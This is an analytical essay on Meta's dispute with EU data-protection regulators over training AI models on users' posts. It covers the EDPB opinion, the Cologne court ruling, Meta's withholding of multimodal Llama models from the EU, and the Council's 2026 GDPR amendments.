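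## Was EU regulation unpredictable?

Meta explained its reasons for calling European regulation "unpredictable" mainly in what it told Axios in July 2024. Its argument can be set out like this:

1. Meta told regulators about its training plan in March 2024 and heard little back. In June, after it had announced the plan publicly, they stopped it and then sent dozens of questions.
2. The law on training AI models with personal data was unsettled.
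3. The United Kingdom had nearly the same law but less uncertainty.
4. So it was reasonable for Meta to withhold its multimodal models from the EU.

The law in question is the GDPR, not the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

### What the regulators told Meta

Meta probably understates how much it heard before June, because enquiries from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had already delayed the launch once.

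Meta's complaint about the order of events is stronger. The DPC seemed satisfied in May, so a company that had planned its launch on that basis could fairly call the June request a surprise.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had overruled Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in an earlier case about Meta, so the company should have expected that satisfying the DPC might not be enough. The dozens of questions from regulators are also less surprising than they sound, because the plan affected users in about thirty countries.

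### What the EDPB settled

The best evidence that the law was unsettled comes from the DPC, Meta's lead regulator. On 4 September 2024, six months after Meta had presented its plan, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, including how a company should show that it could rely on legitimate interests. The request, recorded in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), noted that there was "no harmonised position" among the national authorities.

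The Board answered on 17 December, confirming that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training a model, so consent is not always necessary. One of its examples of an interest that might qualify was developing a conversational agent to assist users, which is close to what Meta wanted to do. A company must still pass the usual three-step test. If the balancing step seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards, but these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

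The DPC had also asked whether a finished model counts as personal data. The Board replied that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To call it anonymous, a company has to show that it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it by querying the model, even unintentionally.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, another company that deploys it should have appropriately checked how the developer trained it. A European start-up that deploys a downloadable model like Llama could therefore inherit part of Meta's legal problem.

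The Board left national authorities to decide, case by case, whether a company passes the test, and did not analyse how the ban on processing sensitive data applies to AI training. But it repeated a warning from the Court of Justice that poses a serious problem for anyone who wants to train on years of Facebook posts. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies.

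Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that the opinion had left companies "partway there", when they had hoped for practical solutions.

Meta went much further in April 2025, claiming in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* that the opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". An Associated Press report published in Fortune, *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025), repeated this without comment. The Board had confirmed that the legal basis Meta chose was available, which was a real gain for the company, but it had not assessed whether Meta's June 2024 plan met the conditions for using that basis.

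Meta was right that the law was unsettled in 2024, but some of that uncertainty came from its own choice not to ask users for consent.

### The comparison with the UK

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would release its multimodal model in the UK but not in the EU. It had already paused training on users' posts in both places, so the pause alone cannot explain the different treatment. A Meta representative told Axios that the difference arose because European regulators were taking much longer than regulators elsewhere to interpret existing law. Meta hoped to begin training on British data after working with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*.

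Meta's expectation about the UK proved correct. In September 2024, three months after the pause, the company announced that it would resume training on British adults' public posts, again on the basis of legitimate interests, with a simpler objection form. In the EU it had to wait until May 2025.

The ICO did not give Meta the legal certainty it lacked in the EU. It stated that it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for complying with the law. Meta still went ahead, because it had only one regulator in the UK and that regulator was willing to monitor what happened. The comparison is better evidence that the EU was slow than that its rules were less clear. But a delay of unknown length is also a form of unpredictability for a company planning a product launch.

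### How training resumed in the EU

Meta launched Meta AI in the EU before it began training on EU users' posts. In March 2025, Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* announced the launch in 41 European countries, initially with only a chat function in six languages. Meta blamed the delay in launching on Europe's "complex regulatory system".

The launch weakens Meta's June 2024 argument that it could not offer Europeans the assistant without training on local data, because Meta released it without having trained on their posts. The product may have been worse as a result, but Meta evidently decided that it was good enough.

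On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin the training, using adults' public posts and comments, as in the 2024 plan, and also people's questions to Meta AI. It promised to honour objections that users had already sent.

The Data Protection Commission listed Meta's improvements in a statement on 21 May. Meta had made the objection form easier to use and made it work inside the apps in every country. It had also given users more notice and told them how to make all their public posts private at once. It had updated its measures for removing identifying details from the training data and for filtering the data sets and the model's output. Several of these changes answered complaints that noyb had made in 2024. The delay therefore gave users some protection, although Meta kept the legal basis it had wanted from the start.

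The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked and said it would keep monitoring, but it did not declare the training lawful. Meta began training on 27 May.

On 14 May noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. In part of noyb's announcement, which Borroni Barale posted to a mailing list (*NOYB sends Meta a cease and desist letter over Ai optimization*), Schrems said that Meta's contacts with the authorities had not led to any "green light". The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) complained that Meta was treating 27 May as a deadline for objections, although the GDPR lets people object at any time.

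### The Cologne ruling

A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025 for an injunction to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. Because these were urgent proceedings, the judges carried out only a summary review, and Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than false.

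The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in an assistant adapted to regional customs. The consumer group had suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or training only on people's conversations with Meta's AI, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative to using the posts.

The judges partly agreed with Meta's critics about users' expectations. They found that users could reasonably expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally planned to start. They still allowed Meta to use older posts because users could object or make those posts private. The court also gave weight to the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, of becoming a world leader in trustworthy AI.

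Sensitive data was a harder problem. The judges had no doubt the training set would contain some, and they held that the exception for information people have made public covers what users post about themselves, but not what they post about others.

Read literally, the GDPR would then have prohibited processing the whole set. The court avoided this result by holding that, when a company is not deliberately seeking sensitive data, the ban takes effect only once the affected person asks for their data to be removed. It took this idea from a 2019 Court of Justice judgment about search engines. The judges acknowledged that the Court of Justice might have to decide the question if the case went to full proceedings.

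The consumer group had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. The court held that Meta did not "combine" data under the Act by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set, because it did not link data about the same person.

In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) called the court's reasoning "fundamentally flawed". Her strongest objection concerns sensitive data, which the GDPR does not allow a company to process on the basis of legitimate interests. The court's analogy with search engines is also weak. A search engine can remove a link when someone asks, but the court itself accepted that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent.

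Pesch also reports, citing two attendees, that the judges said at the hearing that Meta's plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act. One of the attendees was involved on the consumer group's side, and judges may change their minds after a hearing, so this is poor evidence that anyone pressured them. But it does suggest the outcome was hard to predict.

The Hamburg data protection authority was even harder to predict, and its conduct was a better example of unpredictable regulation than anything Meta cited in 2024. In July 2024 the authority published a paper arguing that large language models are not personal data. According to Pesch, the commissioner abandoned that view at the Cologne hearing and announced urgent proceedings against Meta. Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that he intended to prohibit training on Germans' data for at least three months. On 27 May, after the ruling,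 he dropped the plan for the sake of a consistent European position.

A second attempt to stop the training also failed. On 12 August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed an application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, ruling that it had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. Neither German case produced a full judgment on whether the training was lawful. In March 2026 the DPC also decided against noyb on its Irish complaint about the 2024 plan.

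### Did Meta have good reason to withhold the models?

Meta was right that the EU took a long time to clarify its rules on training. But Meta still had to explain why a dispute about training data should prevent a company in Berlin from using a finished model.

Meta released its text-only Llama models in the EU without having trained them on the disputed posts, and it could presumably have done the same with multimodal models. Even if a lack of European data made those models worse, that would not be a reason to forbid European developers to use them.

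The licence also did little to stop the models from processing Europeans' data. Companies outside the EU could still sell EU customers products built on the models, so a French customer's photographs could be fed into a multimodal Llama model even if no French developer had a licence.

Meta kept the exclusion when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. By then the Board had issued its opinion, Meta AI was available in the EU, and Meta was about to announce that it would train on Europeans' posts. If uncertainty about this training had been the main obstacle, Meta should have been ready to relax the exclusion.

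Meta could reply that images carry separate risks. Photographs show bystanders, children and number plates, and people cannot easily object to appearing in someone else's picture. The Cologne court discussed photographs of children, and the Hamburg commissioner raised number plates. But Meta's statement to Axios did not mention these risks, so it is conjecture that they led Meta to withhold the models. The risks would also apply in the UK and Norway, where Meta did license the models.

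Another possible reply is that releasing weights is riskier than running a chatbot. Meta can change or withdraw its own assistant, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a regulator later found personal data in the model, Meta would have no good remedy. This would be a sensible concern, but the idea that it motivated Meta is also conjecture, and Meta took the same risk with its text-only models.

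Concern about the AI Act is better documented. The Decoder reported that Meta blamed uncertainty about the law for the exclusion of Llama 4, and in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So the Act might explain why Meta kept the exclusion in 2025. But this explanation does not fit what Axios reported about the original decision, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models also cover text-only models.

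Regulators were still sending Meta questions in July 2024, so it could reasonably have held back a new kind of model for a few months. An indefinite refusal was much harder to justify, and became more so as the training dispute moved towards a settlement.

### Reactions to the refusal

Axios and ITPro both compared Meta with Apple, which had said in June 2024 that it would hold back some AI features from the EU. Axios wrote that American technology companies were increasingly willing to withhold products from Europeans, and that it expected a "showdown" with regulators.

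The comparison with Apple is only partly apt. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, saying that its requirements to make products work with competitors' products could harm users' privacy and security. Apple was withholding features from consumers, whereas Meta was mainly withholding a tool from developers. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's vice-president, called Apple's decision a "stunning, open declaration" that it was another way of disabling competition, ITPro reported. That criticism is harder to apply to Meta, which was giving its models away.

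One can also read Meta's refusal as pressure on regulators. In September 2024, shortly before it released Llama 3.2, Meta signed an open letter on AI regulation in Europe with Spotify, Ericsson and other companies. The signatories complained of inconsistent decisions by data protection authorities and warned that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal models. They asked for quick, harmonised decisions on the use of European data for training.

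The letter shows that Meta wanted the rules to change and used the missing models as an argument. It doesn't prove that Meta withheld them for that purpose, since a company with a sincere legal worry would also have lobbied for clearer rules. But Meta was partly responsible for the loss it warned about. The European companies that signed may simply have wanted to use the models.

### The rules in late 2026

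EU governments now want to write Meta's legal basis for AI training into the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amendments the Commission had proposed a year earlier. A new Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for developing and operating AI (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People would keep the right to object.

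The Council's text would also create a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it. If that were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. This would give companies like Meta a firmer rule for a problem the Cologne court solved by analogy.

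noyb condemned the text in noyb's *AI* (2026) as "digital expropriation" and said that it would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen's reading is more cautious. He points out that a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people affected, because that is part of relying on legitimate interests. This seems closer to the text, though noyb is right that some of the safeguards it mentions, such as the right to object, already exist.

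None of this is law yet. The Council can start negotiating a final text only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects that to happen in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). He also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb counted Germany among the position's supporters. In early October, the groups in the Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

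Several technology companies had planned to train their models on data from private messages that people's AI agents or similar tools could access. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026, that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that the companies had committed not to do it. It added that they may use sensitive data for training only in full compliance with the law.

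The DPC did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Meta was one of them. In March 2026 Meta added an exception to its promise not to train on private messages between friends and family that lets it train on messages someone in a chat chooses to share with its AI features. The others in the chat may not know this has happened, which is one of the DPC's concerns about AI agents.
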